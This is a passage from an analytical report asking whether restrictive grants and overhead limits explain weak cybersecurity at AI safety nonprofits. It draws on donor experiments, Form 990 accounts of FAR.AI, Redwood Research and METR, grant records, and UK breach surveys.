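This result partly supports and partly weakens the funding explanation of weak security. Small donors do avoid paying for overhead when they can. But having one large donor agree to pay for it nearly doubled what everyone else gave, so overhead need not go unpaid just because most donors dislike it. The nonprofit charity: water permanently uses this arrangement, with a separate group of private donors covering all its overhead.

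The near-doubling came from one mailing for one charity, so it may not be typical. *Is “overhead” a tainted word?* (Qu and Levine Daniel, 2020) reviews a later online experiment in which having another donor cover the overhead did not always make people more likely to give. UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* reports a warning that averages drawn only from published studies of giving are likely to overstate the effects.

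Researchers also disagree about why donors dislike overhead. Uri Gneezy argues that people want to feel that their own money reached the cause. Donors might instead take high costs as a sign of inefficiency. In *What drives overhead aversion in charity?*, Cagala, Rincke and Tuset Cueva (2023) tested these two explanations in two districts of the Protestant Church in Bavaria, which have about 35,000 adult members. Each year the districts write to every member to ask for a donation, suggesting between €5 and €100 depending on income. In 2016 some of the letters mentioned lower fundraising costs, which the church described either as a gain in efficiency or as a way for donations to do more good.

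On average, neither description changed how many people gave or how much. The researchers then looked separately at strongly committed donors, who they predicted would have given at least the suggested amount anyway. When these donors read about efficiency, they gave 21.1 per cent more, and the share giving more than the suggestion rose from 28.5 to 42.7 per cent. Reading that donations would do more good had no effect on strongly committed donors and made weakly committed members less likely to give.

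The church's letters described the same refund of costs in different words, so the conclusion depends on whether members understood the difference as the researchers intended. Still, if strongly committed donors object mainly to waste, a committed foundation might accept high security costs once it knew what the money was for. Someone who gives €25 to repair an organ is a poor guide to how a foundation's staff would behave, but probably no worse a guide than someone who receives an unexpected letter.

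### What wording can change

Donors don't treat all overhead alike. Qu and Levine Daniel cite laboratory experiments in which people were more willing to pay for fundraising than for salaries. This is a problem for security funding, because salaries make up much of the cost of security.

Qu and Levine Daniel ran their own experiment with 1,482 Americans who had donated in the previous five years. Each person chose which of two imaginary disaster charities should get $100. Charity A supplied food, water and medical help, while charity B rebuilt homes and prepared communities for the next disaster. The researchers changed one thing at a time:

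| What participants read | Share who chose charity A |
|---|---|
| Both charities spend 5% on overhead | 72% |
| A spends 26% on overhead and B spends 5% | 39% |
| The same, with a brief explanation that A's overhead builds long-term capacity | 48% |
| The same, without the word "overhead" | 55% |

Higher overhead reduced the share of people choosing charity A by 33 percentage points, and better wording reversed about half of that drop (16 points). The choice was hypothetical, and wording may matter less to people spending real money.

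The amount of overhead donors will accept seems to depend on the type of charity and perhaps on what they compare it with. In the survey experiment *How High Is Too High?*, each participant saw a charity with an overhead ratio of 5, 20, 35 or 50 per cent. Donations to human services charities fell substantially at 35 per cent, but donations to health care charities did not fall until 50 per cent. Qu and Levine Daniel's participants avoided a charity at 26 per cent, perhaps because they could also see one with lower overhead. The nonprofit in the earlier budget would have an overhead ratio of only about 15 per cent after hiring its security engineer. A funder might accept that ratio when judging the nonprofit alone but object to it when comparing the nonprofit with a rival at 9 per cent.

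Among these experiments, *Overhead As Investment* (2021) comes closest to studying the people who fund AI safety. It recruited members of the effective altruism community, which tries to do as much good as possible with its donations and includes many supporters of AI safety work. They and a sample of online workers chose whether to give a fixed sum to a charity's overhead or to its programmes. Participants were more likely to choose overhead when the researchers described it in terms of the donations it brought in than when they gave it as a percentage.

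So people who think hard about charity can also be influenced by how a cost is presented. But the overhead in that study was fundraising, and a charity can report how many dollars each dollar of fundraising brings in. It can only produce a similar figure for a security engineer by estimating the cost of breaches that haven't happened.

None of these experiments observed a foundation deciding on a grant. Foundation staff can ask what the IT line covers, request a revised budget and talk to the director, so they could be better than the public at judging overhead. But a few of them may decide most of an organisation's income, so a single foundation with a rigid overhead rule could do more damage than thousands of small donors who dislike overhead.

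### Falling ratios

If the starvation cycle works as Gregory and Howard described, overhead should fall over time. Lecy and Searing tested this with 288,160 American tax returns from 1985 to 2007. They estimated how the overhead ratio changed from year to year, controlling for each nonprofit's revenue and field of work.

| Share of total spending | 1985 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | 19.1% | 15.3% |
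| Fundraising | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| All overhead | 20.9% | 18.3% |

Reported overhead fell by 2.6 percentage points, and administration alone fell by 3.8 points. Large organisations were over-represented in these data, so Lecy and Searing checked the result with a nearly complete set of returns from 1998 and 2003. Comparing nonprofits of similar size, they found that overhead had also fallen among those with revenues above $100,000.

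In Lecy and Searing's yearly estimates, however, overhead reached its lowest point in 2003 and had risen by almost half a percentage point by 2007. A self-reinforcing loop should have kept pushing overhead down, unless overhead had already reached some kind of floor.

The drop of 2.6 percentage points is also modest in money. For the nonprofit in the earlier budget, with an income of $2.97m, it would be about $77,000 a year, well under half the engineer's salary. Lecy and Searing found that professional fees and ordinary staff pay fell as shares of spending, while executive pay rose and benefits and operating costs hardly changed. An engineer's salary would count as ordinary staff pay. However, the returns don't separate engineers' pay from receptionists', so they can't show whether any organisation cut security.

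Lecy and Searing acknowledged that they could not tell how much of the decline came from real cuts and how much from changes in reporting, and assumed it was a mixture. They also cited evidence that charities misreport more when competition for money is fierce.

A nonprofit doesn't even need to misreport to change its ratio. Take the three projects from the earlier budget and suppose that the funders agree to pay for the engineer in whichever way the director asks:

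| How the nonprofit books the engineer | Direct costs | Overhead | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No engineer | $2,700,000 | $270,000 | 9.1% |
| As a shared cost | $2,700,000 | $470,000 | 14.8% |
| As a direct cost of the three projects | $2,900,000 | $270,000 | 8.5% |

The last two rows describe the same engineer protecting the same laptops. Someone who measured security by the overhead ratio would conclude that the nonprofit in the bottom row was the worst protected of the three, but the only one without an engineer is in the top row.

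### Overhead and results

A low ratio matters only if it does some harm. Altamimi and Liu (2019), in *The Nonprofit Starvation Cycle*, a conference paper that borrowed Gregory and Howard's title, compared overhead with attendance at American arts and cultural nonprofits. Leaving out the other factors, their model has the form

attendance = a + b₁x + b₂x²

where x is the overhead ratio. If b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative, attendance first rises with overhead and then falls, with its peak at x = −b₁/(2b₂). In data from 2008 to 2016, with a sample size of 34,506, the peak came at 31 per cent for all attendance, 30 per cent for free attendance and 37 per cent for paid attendance.

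The two researchers later extended the data to 2018, with 22,328 organisations. They describe the results in *Nonprofits may need to spend about one-third of their budget on overhead*, an article in The Conversation. Attendance was highest at an overhead ratio of 35 per cent. It was 9 per cent lower at organisations that spent far too little on overhead and 30 per cent lower at those that spent far too much.

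The inverted U is a correlation between overhead and visitor numbers, and some of it could arise because visitor numbers affect overhead. A museum with a popular exhibition may hire more office staff because it has the money. Arts organisations also spend heavily on marketing, which brings in visitors directly, unlike spending on computer security. Altamimi and Liu decline to recommend a new benchmark for overhead because the best level depends on what an organisation does. They note, for example, that museums have to spend more than most nonprofits on security to protect their collections.

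An evaluator that holds other companies' secrets resembles a museum in that respect. But the study measured attendance, which could stay high at a poorly secured museum until it was burgled. An evaluator might likewise publish plenty of good research despite weak security, so even a perfect study of overhead and research output could miss the resulting harm.

### Do restrictions lower overhead?

Most of this research concerns overhead in general, but the second link in the chain concerns only the effect of restrictions. Two groups of researchers have looked for evidence of that effect in accounting data.

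Shon, Hamidullah and McDougle (2019), in *Revenue Structure and Spending Behavior in Nonprofit Organizations*, studied 16,035 American nonprofits from 2008 to 2012. Reliance on restricted revenue was associated with less freedom to spend on administration, as the claim predicts, but so was reliance on unrestricted revenue, which the claim doesn't predict. Organisations with a wider mix of revenue had more flexibility. Heavy dependence on one source of money may therefore matter as much as any conditions attached to it, so an evaluator with one main funder could have less flexibility even if that funder imposed no restrictions.

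ChiaKo Hung and Jessica Berrett studied how funding restrictions related to the services that American arts nonprofits delivered from 2011 to 2018. The NonProfit Times reports that organisations with more restricted money delivered fewer services, and that the relationship was stronger where most of the restrictions were permanent. This suggests that restrictions do some harm, but not that the harm comes from underfunding administration.

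*How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?* (Walsh, 2025) is the closest thing to a causal test. It follows 567 nonprofits that received unrestricted gifts from the philanthropist MacKenzie Scott between 2020 and 2022. The gifts averaged $8.4m, and most recipients had little or no warning, so they couldn't have started spending in advance.

Walsh first wrote the starvation cycle as a limit on what a nonprofit can spend:

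ι ≤ W + (1 − η)D

Here ι is spending on indirect costs, W is the nonprofit's own money, D is its donations and η is the share of donations it isn't allowed to spend on indirect costs. In the earlier budget, D is $2.97m, η is about 0.91 and W is zero, so the limit on indirect spending is $270,000 and the nonprofit can't hire the engineer. If it had $200,000 of its own, the same restrictions would make no difference.

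Walsh reasoned that if a limit on indirect costs holds nonprofits back, they should devote a larger share of their spending to those costs after receiving an unrestricted gift. To test this, Walsh matched each recipient with four nonprofits of similar size and finances that got no gift, and compared the changes in the two groups.

Recipients increased their spending a great deal, but the share going to overhead rose by only an estimated 0.75 percentage points, small enough to be due to chance. Nonprofits that had relied more on restricted money did not show a larger increase. Walsh concluded that the starvation cycle had not been constraining these organisations.

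This is the best evidence against the second link, and it deserves considerable weight. It is weaker on security, because security spending can be small relative to a recipient's budget. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 0.4 points to a rise of about 1.9. The average recipient spent $22.3m a year, so a $200,000 security engineer would add only 0.9 points. Many recipients could have hired one without Walsh being able to detect it. American tax returns have a separate line for IT, but Walsh's published results give only the overall overhead ratio, and no published study appears to isolate the effect of restrictions on IT or security spending.

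A constant overhead share also means more money for overhead when total spending grows. Two years after the gift, recipients' annual spending was $4.2m higher, an increase of about half the average gift. If 15 per cent of that went to overhead, it would provide $630,000 a year, enough for several engineers. Security has large fixed costs, so it could improve considerably as an organisation grew, even if the overhead ratio stayed the same. However, that improvement would come from having more money, and a large restricted grant with a decent indirect cost rate might have done as well.

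Scott also looked for nonprofits with stable finances, experienced leaders and a record of results, which are the least likely to be underspending on overhead. A young evaluator with a dozen staff and two grants could be much worse off. Walsh acknowledges that some recipients may have raised their overhead share while others lowered it, which the average would not show.

Finally, the test assumes that a nonprofit without restrictions would spend the same share on overhead as it grew. In Lecy and Searing's data, reported overhead ratios decline with size once revenue passes about $550,000. If recipients' ratios would otherwise have fallen slightly, a constant ratio could hide some relief from restrictions. The effect is probably less than a percentage point, but so is the cost of the engineer.

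### Reasons to keep a limit

Donors have some good reasons for limiting overhead. *On the association between donor-imposed financial inflexibility and future donations* describes restrictions partly as a way for donors to monitor managers, whom they can't watch directly. Lecy and Searing mention real abuses, including the fraud William Aramony committed at United Way of America and the Cancer Fund of America's spending of more than two thirds of its budget on fundraising.

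Walsh's results give some support to the worry that managers with unrestricted money will raise their own pay. Two years after Scott's gifts, a recipient's highest-paid employee earned $20,900 (9 per cent) more than they would have otherwise. The next four earned an average of $13,100 (13.6 per cent) more, and other employees earned $2,700 (5.8 per cent) more. If the raises were permanent but the extra donations that followed the gift were not, Walsh estimates that the top five would eventually receive 23 cents of every dollar of the gift and those donations combined.

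Walsh interprets the raises as a sign that restrictions had been constraining managers, but acknowledges that better pay might have improved retention or performance. In a version of the analysis that gave small nonprofits more weight, the top employee's raise was significantly smaller where more of the earlier revenue had been restricted, but the difference was not significant in the version Walsh prefers for analysing pay. Higher salaries might in any case be worth the money for an evaluator that competes with technology companies for security staff.

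In Altamimi and Liu's figures, attendance suffered more from far too much overhead than from far too little, which is another reason for caution. A foundation without the staff to examine every budget may also find a fixed percentage easy to apply and hard for a persuasive director to negotiate away.

These arguments all support limiting overhead in general, and security is a small and unusual part of overhead. A funder worried about executive pay gains nothing by refusing to pay for a security engineer. It could keep a 10 per cent limit on all other overhead and fund security on a separate budget line, which would also let it check whether the nonprofit had spent the money on security. The nonprofit would still have to ask for this funding, or the funder would have to know enough about security to offer it.

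## Grant records and accounts of AI safety organisations

The funding explanation starts from the claim that donors restrict their grants to particular projects. This is the easiest part of the explanation to check, because many funders publish short descriptions of their grants and American charities have to publish their tax returns.

The sample consists of METR, Apollo Research, FAR.AI, Redwood Research, SecureBio, Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety and AVERI. FAR.AI is a Californian nonprofit that does technical research and tests frontier models. Redwood Research studies how people can keep control of AI systems that might act against them. Epoch AI publishes data on trends in AI, and the Center for AI Safety is a nonprofit in San Francisco. Only some of the eight organisations test unreleased models, but several of the eight share donors.

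### Labels on the grants

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder in the sample. It advises donors, chiefly the foundation Good Ventures, on which grants to make. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does the same for the investor Jaan Tallinn, among others. The Audacious Project, housed at the conference organisation TED, brings donors together to fund a few large projects.

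| Recipient | Funder | Date | Amount | Length | Purpose in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Audacious Project | 2024 | About $17m | – | METR's share of Canary, a project with the research institute RAND |
| METR | SFF | 2025 | $548,000 | – | – |
| Apollo Research | Coefficient Giving | June 2023 | $1,535,480 | – | Startup costs |
| Apollo Research | Coefficient Giving | After June 2023 | $2,178,700 | – | General support |
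| FAR.AI | Coefficient Giving | April 2024 | $1,800,000 | Two years | FAR Futures, a programme of events and outreach |
| FAR.AI | Coefficient Giving | June 2024 | $12,000,000 | – | Grants from FAR.AI to other researchers |
| FAR.AI | Coefficient Giving | September 2025 | $28,675,000 | Three years | A bigger research team, a governance team and related costs |
| Center for AI Safety | Good Ventures | 2023 | $9,185,729 | – | – |
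| Center for AI Safety | Eight other funders | 2023–2024 | About $3.8m | – | – |

Apollo Research received the most flexible funding. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* describes a grant for startup costs, which could easily include laptops, accounts and someone to manage them. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — General Support* describes a grant for the organisation's work and states no narrower purpose.

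The $28.7m grant to FAR.AI is harder to classify. Longterm Wiki, an online database, reproduces the funder's description in *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. The money is for expanding the technical research team, starting an internship and fellowship programme, building a governance team and "related costs". An accountant could treat the grant as restricted because it has a stated purpose. But that purpose covers much of what FAR.AI does, and a director could reasonably argue that protecting a bigger research team is a related cost.

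METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes Canary as a collaboration to develop evaluations of dangerous capabilities and put them to use. METR was already doing this work, so receiving funding under the project's name probably restricted it very little.

Two of FAR.AI's other grants have much narrower purposes. Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — AI Field Building* lists a grant for a single programme of events and outreach. Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting* lists one for making grants to other people, so FAR.AI couldn't use it for its own security unless the agreement let it spend some of the money on administration.

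Longterm Wiki also lists five smaller grants to FAR.AI between 2023 and 2025, worth about $4.9m in all. Three of them, worth about $3.6m, have the label "general support". Adding these to the grants in the table gives a total of $81.6m:

| Kind of purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General support or startup costs | $7.3m | 9% |
| A broad purpose close to the recipient's main work | $45.7m | 56% |
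| A narrow purpose | $13.8m | 17% |
| No purpose in the record | $14.8m | 18% |

About 82 per cent of the recorded money can therefore be classified. Nearly nine tenths of that has some stated purpose, which supports the first link. However, narrow purposes account for only about a fifth of it, and most of the narrow money was for regranting. Saying that donors pay for "projects" is accurate for the labels here but exaggerates how tightly the grants restrict the recipients.

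These percentages come from a small set of grants, in which FAR.AI received 58 per cent of the money. Another reader might put Canary or the team expansion in a different row. The total includes no grants to SecureBio, AVERI, Redwood Research or Epoch AI.

Tax records are less informative about what grants are for. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, compiled from funders' tax returns, lists four grants to FAR.AI for 2025, totalling $15.4m. The stated purpose of the largest, at $14.4m, is "public, societal benefit", which would describe almost anything a charity does. The total above excludes these four grants because some may be payments of grants already counted.

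### Overhead rates and security budgets

In the earlier budget, the indirect cost rate mattered more than the restriction, but none of the public grant descriptions quoted above gives an indirect cost rate or a limit on overhead. None mentions the recipient's security either.

The same problem affects the other funders. METR names Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AISI among its supporters but does not give the terms of their support. It also earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. Because the Office is buying services, the price could include a share of METR's security costs. The sample contains no grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which also funds AI safety work.

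So the 10 per cent in the invented budget may be low or high by the field's standards. The approved budgets behind these grants would show the actual rate and whether anyone had asked for money for security.

SFF's grant to METR has a different kind of condition. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* lists it as $120,000 plus a matching pledge of $428,000, which METR would presumably receive only as other donors gave. Matching doesn't restrict what METR can buy, but it makes 78 per cent of the grant uncertain, and a director might not want to promise someone a salary from that money. SFF labels several grants to other organisations "general support". Those in the same listing range from $55,000 to $269,000, so most would not fund a $200,000 engineer for a year.

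### FAR.AI's tax return

Three parts of a charity's Form 990 are relevant to security funding:

- Net assets are what a charity owns minus what it owes. The form separates net assets with donor restrictions from those without.
- The table of expenses has columns for programmes, fundraising, and management and general costs. The last of these is roughly what people mean by administrative overhead.
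- The same table has a line for information technology.

FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* lists its returns up to the one for 2024. Civic Intelligence, a website that republishes tax data, gives these figures from that return:

| Entry | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $24,293,765 |
| Total spending | $8,602,996 |
| Management and general spending | $1,085,613 |
| Information technology, all columns | $1,925,821 |
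| Information technology, management column | $1,719 |
| Net assets with donor restrictions, end of year | $14,797,659 |
| Net assets without donor restrictions, end of year | $7,662,208 |

FAR.AI's return shows that donor restrictions applied to 66 per cent of its net assets at the end of 2024, up from 21 per cent a year earlier. This appears to support the view that restricted funding weakens security.

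Much of FAR.AI's restricted money was probably meant for other researchers. Coefficient Giving awarded FAR.AI a $12m grant for regranting in June 2024, and FAR.AI passed on $1.46m to other researchers that year. If FAR.AI booked the whole $12m in 2024 and took the $1.46m from it, $10.54m of the restricted balance had yet to be passed on. Excluding that money, 64 per cent of net assets would be unrestricted.

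FAR.AI's unrestricted balance is more relevant to hiring, and it grew by $2.3m in 2024. Under American accounting rules, all of a charity's spending reduces this balance, and restricted money moves into it only once the charity has met the donor's condition. The $2.3m is therefore what was left after FAR.AI had paid for everything it did that year. At $200,000 a year, the increase alone would pay a security engineer for more than 11 years.

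Low overhead rates could not have used up this money either. FAR.AI's management spending equalled 14.4 per cent of its programme spending. If restricted grants had paid for every programme and each had allowed only 10 per cent for overhead, the shortfall would have been about $334,000. FAR.AI began the year with $5.3m in unrestricted net assets, 16 times that shortfall.

By Walsh's formula, FAR.AI had so much money of its own that its grants could hardly have prevented it from hiring one engineer. It was already well funded before its 2024 surplus, ending 2023 with $5.3m after spending only $2.8m that year.

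Its board may still have had good reasons not to spend the money. The unrestricted balance at the end of 2024 would have covered nearly 11 months of spending at that year's rate, a sensible reserve for a fast-growing organisation. A board that keeps a reserve because it fears losing a grant is also responding to donors' behaviour, but not to restrictions on how it can spend their grants.

### Time restrictions and purpose restrictions

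Donors can restrict a gift by purpose or by time, and only a purpose restriction affects what the recipient can buy.

Suppose a foundation promises a nonprofit $600,000 for general support, in three yearly instalments of $200,000. The nonprofit will usually record the full $600,000 as revenue in the first year. At the end of that year, $400,000 will still appear under net assets with donor restrictions because those instalments aren't due yet. But the nonprofit may spend every instalment on a security engineer.

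Now suppose the $600,000 is for a test of whether models can help with virology. The nonprofit can't spend it on a shared engineer in any of the three years unless the grant's budget includes some security. At the end of the first year, the two grants could produce identical figures on a Form 990, but the notes to a charity's audited accounts usually separate them.

The restricted balance can also change greatly even if donors' attitudes do not. At the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit outside the sample, it fell from $6.25m to $0.20m during 2025 while the unrestricted balance rose by $3.18m, according to MIRI's *Independent Auditors Report for 2025*. MIRI may have spent a restricted grant, or reached the year for which a donor had promised the money.

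A restricted balance of zero at year-end doesn't prove that donors imposed no restrictions. If a charity receives a project grant in February and spends it all by November, none of it appears in the December balance. The accounts of the Future of Life Institute (2026), another nonprofit outside the sample, show $4.3m of net assets at the end of 2025, all without donor restrictions. That balance alone doesn't show how much restricted money the institute received and spent during the year.

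Redwood Research is a clearer case. It also had no restricted net assets at the end of 2024, and Civic Intelligence puts its total revenue for that year at $22,060, so it can't have spent much new restricted money. It spent $2.9m, mostly from its reserves, and had $6.5m left, enough for a little over two years at that rate. So if Redwood lacked a security engineer in 2024, the terms of its grants don't explain why.

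### Why none of these lines measures security

The accounts of three organisations in the sample allow a rough comparison. METR's figures come from ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, except for its overhead ratio, which is calculated from a figure in GiveRadar's *Model Evaluation and Threat Research*. Both websites use METR's tax return.

| 2024 | FAR.AI | Redwood Research | METR |
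|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $8.6m | $2.9m | $8.2m |
| Share spent on management and fundraising | 12.6% | 9.4% | 16% |
| Information technology | $1,926,000 | $270,000 | – |
| Of which in the management column | $1,719 | $5,603 | – |
| Net assets | $22.5m | $6.5m | $5.4m |
| Of which unrestricted | $7.7m | $6.5m | – |

All three overhead ratios are below the 18.3 per cent average that Lecy and Searing found for American nonprofits in 2007. The ratios depend heavily on bookkeeping, so the low figures may not indicate a starvation cycle.

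FAR.AI counted 22.5 per cent each of officers' pay, other wages, payroll taxes and employee benefits as management costs. It did the same with 67.4 per cent each of legal and accounting fees. These exact matches suggest that FAR.AI's accountants applied fixed percentages and did not track what each person did. If so, a security engineer costing $200,000 would add about $45,000 to management costs and $155,000 to programme costs.

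Redwood's return, by contrast, lists all of the chief executive's pay, $283,465 including benefits, under programmes. A chief executive who directs research may well spend much of their time on it, but a rule like FAR.AI's would have moved about $64,000 of this pay into management. This would have raised Redwood's overhead ratio from 9.4 to 11.6 per cent with no change in the work its staff did.

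Most of the spending on the information technology line is probably unrelated to security. FAR.AI put 99.9 per cent of its IT spending under programmes, which would make sense if the money went mainly on computing for experiments. Redwood's IT line doesn't seem to include all of its computing. Redwood's tax return lists payments of $623,000 to DigitalOcean, Lambda Cloud and OpenAI for computing and access to models, more than twice the amount on the IT line. Some of those payments presumably appear under office expenses.

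Security spending could be in almost any row of a charity's accounts. A security engineer's salary belongs under wages and an outside tester's fee under fees for services, while a subscription to security software would probably count as IT. Some useful protections, such as a rule that researchers delete transcripts after a project, would not appear in the accounts. A charity could double its security budget without a visible change in any row, and its IT spending could rise just as much because it ran bigger experiments on the same badly protected servers.

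Small organisations report even less. Charities with less than $200,000 in revenue and less than $500,000 in assets may use a shorter form, 990-EZ. Epoch AI used it for a return signed in November 2025, and Civic Intelligence lists $4,000 of information technology among the other expenses on that return. Epoch AI has existed since 2022 and is well known for its data, so the return probably covers only the early months of a new legal entity. The $4,000 therefore can't be taken as the full amount Epoch AI spent on protecting its work.

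### METR's income and its rule on developers' money

METR, the best-known evaluator in the sample that is still a charity, had revenue of $13.6m in 2024. Contributions made up 99.7 per cent of this and investment income the rest. It spent $8.2m, leaving a surplus of $5.4m, enough for nearly eight months of spending at that rate. The surplus equalled METR's entire net assets, which is consistent with GiveRadar's date of 2024 for its founding as a legal entity.

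By November 2026, METR listed 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, as well as leadership and policy teams. Its donors include the Audacious Project, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and several pooled funds. METR doesn't name Coefficient Giving, the field's biggest funder, as a donor, which makes it less dependent on that funder than FAR.AI or Apollo Research appears to have been.

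Some of METR's money is unrestricted. In *Why donate?*, METR asks for gifts through the platform every.org, which passes them on as unrestricted donations. The public figures don't show how much METR receives this way or how much of its balance was unrestricted in 2024.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) credits donors with helping the organisation to hire an experienced chief operating officer and other operations staff, and to turn some infrastructure contractors into full-time employees. METR has therefore found a way to pay for shared functions, whether through unrestricted gifts, overhead allowances or project budgets that include these posts.

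METR has never accepted funding from AI companies. It uses a significant number of free tokens (units of text that a model reads or writes) for evaluations, research and engineering. These tokens free up money for salaries only if METR would otherwise have bought them.

The rule also bars METR from accepting donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, described an earlier, less strict policy. It allowed gifts from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, provided that these gifts made up less than half of METR's funding.

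Refusing this money protects METR's independence, because companies can't threaten to withdraw funding they don't provide. But it also means METR can't charge developers for protecting their secrets, so donors and a few public bodies have to pay for that protection.

FAR.AI charges for-profit developers market rates where practical, but limits this income to 10 per cent of its annual revenue. The limit for 2024 would have been about $2.4m. It earned only $429,000 from all customers that year, or 1.8 per cent of its total revenue, so it could have charged developers considerably more for security before reaching the limit.

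### Few funders and short grants

Even unrestricted money may be hard to spend on a permanent employee if it could stop next year. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving's public appeal to other donors, acknowledges that the organisation and Good Ventures provide a large share of philanthropic funding for AI safety. In the sample above, they account for about 68 per cent of recorded funding. That figure probably overstates their share across the whole field, because many of the sample's records come from Coefficient Giving.

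Some recipients depend heavily on one source. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists $13.0m in grants to the Center for AI Safety for 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures provided 71 per cent of that in two grants, both made in 2023. According to Grantable, FAR.AI received $15.4m in 2025, 94 per cent of it through the National Philanthropic Trust. The trust manages donor-advised funds, accounts from which people recommend gifts to charities, so the money could have come from one donor or several.

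Coefficient Giving argues in its appeal that the whole field is underfunded. It estimates that philanthropists gave $9bn to $15bn to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety in 2024, which implies $450m to $750m for AI safety. It particularly wants more donors to support policy groups, whose influence can depend on who funds them, and good projects that Good Ventures prefers not to fund. The past grants it praises include funding for research on protecting model weights, but it doesn't mention its own grantees' security as a gap that other donors could fill.

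Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees don't want a single source to provide most of their money, so a dollar from another donor can bring in about one more from Good Ventures. For such a grantee, a new gift of $100,000 might be enough to hire the $200,000 engineer, and losing a $100,000 donor could leave it unable to afford the engineer.

The length of a grant affects whether an organisation can keep security staff. Suppose a funder gives one-year unrestricted grants and renews them 80 per cent of the time. A security engineer who starts today has a 64 per cent chance (0.8²) of still having a funded post in the third year. A three-year grant of the same annual amount would guarantee the salary for all three years. The grants above whose descriptions mention a length run for two or three years, which is long enough to hire someone and get useful work done. But Coefficient Giving tied those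 grants to specific purposes, and the public description of its general support for Apollo Research doesn't give a length.

Having several funders would make a sudden collapse less likely. If four funders each provide a quarter of a nonprofit's income and decide independently, with the same 80 per cent chance of renewal, the chance of losing all of them in one year is 0.16 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for a nonprofit with one funder. But the chance of losing at least one of the four is 59 per cent, so smaller cuts become more common. Funders in this field may also not decide independently, because Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, and a change in its opinion of a grantee could affect several of them at once.

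Uncertain income could harm a nonprofit's security more than its research. A research project that ends early may still produce a paper, but an intrusion detection system is of little use once nobody monitors it. A nonprofit can also cut its research staff one person at a time, while it may have only one security engineer and so be unable to cut security gradually.

Still, these organisations hire researchers under the same uncertainty. Redwood had almost no revenue in 2024 and paid its chief scientist $322,610, including benefits. A director willing to take that risk to employ a scientist could also take it to employ a security engineer. Organisations could also manage the risk more cheaply by buying security advice and monitoring from an outside firm on a one-year contract. Short grants therefore explain a preference for contractors better than they explain a complete lack of security.

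Pay may be a more serious obstacle. Barnes wrote that fundraising constrained METR's recruitment to some degree, especially because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. She was talking about researchers and engineers in general, but security engineers have similar alternatives. At $200,000, a security engineer would have been the second-highest-paid person on FAR.AI's 2024 return, ahead of the chief operating officer. The research scientist and research engineer on the return earned between $141,000 and $145,000. A director with plenty of unrestricted money might still hesitate to pay a security engineer so much more than the researchers.

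## Surveys of cybersecurity in charities and small businesses

A charity's accounts rarely show what it spends on security, but researchers can use surveys to find out which protections it has. They can also compare charities with businesses, which don't depend on restricted grants. If charities have weaker security than businesses of the same size, their funding could be the reason. Otherwise, size or skill is a better explanation for any weaknesses.

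The most thorough data are British. For the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the research firm Ipsos questioned random samples of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 registered charities between August and December 2025. In the previous 12 months, 43 per cent of the businesses and 28 per cent of the charities had identified a breach or attack.

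The survey includes failed attacks, so the lower figure for charities does not necessarily mean they are safer. Most of the attacks were phishing, meaning fraudulent emails and websites that try to trick staff into giving away passwords or installing harmful software. Among organisations that had identified any breach or attack, 51 per cent of businesses and 57 per cent of charities had seen only phishing. So about 21 per cent of all businesses and 12 per cent of all charities had noticed any other kind of attack.

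### Breaches that nobody notices

An organisation can report only the breaches it knows about. The share that report a breach, r, is roughly

r = p × d

where p is the share that suffer one and d is the share of those that notice. Imagine a group of evaluators with good monitoring, of which 20 per cent suffer an intrusion each year and nine in ten of those notice. A survey would find a breach rate of 18 per cent. In a second group, without monitoring, 40 per cent suffer an intrusion but only a quarter of those notice, so the survey would find a rate of 10 per cent. The second group has twice as many intrusions and looks much safer.

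British charities may report fewer breaches than businesses because they detect fewer. Reported breach rates rise with size, from 42 per cent of businesses with fewer than ten staff to 69 per cent of those with 250 or more, and DSIT suggests that small organisations may be worse at spotting attacks. If charities and businesses were attacked equally often, charities would have to detect attacks about 65 per cent as often as businesses to produce the reported rates of 28 per cent for charities and 43 per cent for businesses. A difference that large is plausible, since 19 per cent of charities used security monitoring tools, compared with 32 per cent of businesses.

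Fewer attacks could also explain the lower breach rates among smaller organisations. People can notice a crude phishing email without special software, and a charity with three email accounts presumably receives fewer of them than a firm with thirty. We can't tell from the breach rates whether small organisations are attacked less or detect less, so the rates are poor evidence for or against the claim that restricted funding weakens security. Data on the protections organisations have in place are more informative.

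### The protections charities lack

| Protection | Businesses | Charities | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access only from devices the organisation owns | 66% | 35% | 31 |
| Firewalls covering the whole network | 74% | 45% | 29 |
| An agreed procedure for fraudulent emails | 58% | 36% | 22 |
| A rule requiring strong passwords | 74% | 56% | 18 |
| A policy of installing security updates within 14 days | 34% | 20% | 14 |
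| Security monitoring tools | 32% | 19% | 13 |
| Two-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) | 47% | 38% | 9 |
| Administrator rights limited to certain users | 73% | 65% | 8 |
| A formal plan for responding to incidents | 25% | 19% | 6 |

Charities are behind on every measure in the table. The largest gap is in providing laptops for all staff, which is expensive, so a tight budget could explain it. But charities are also behind on setting password rules and telling staff what to do with a suspicious email, which are free, so a tight budget can't be the whole cause.

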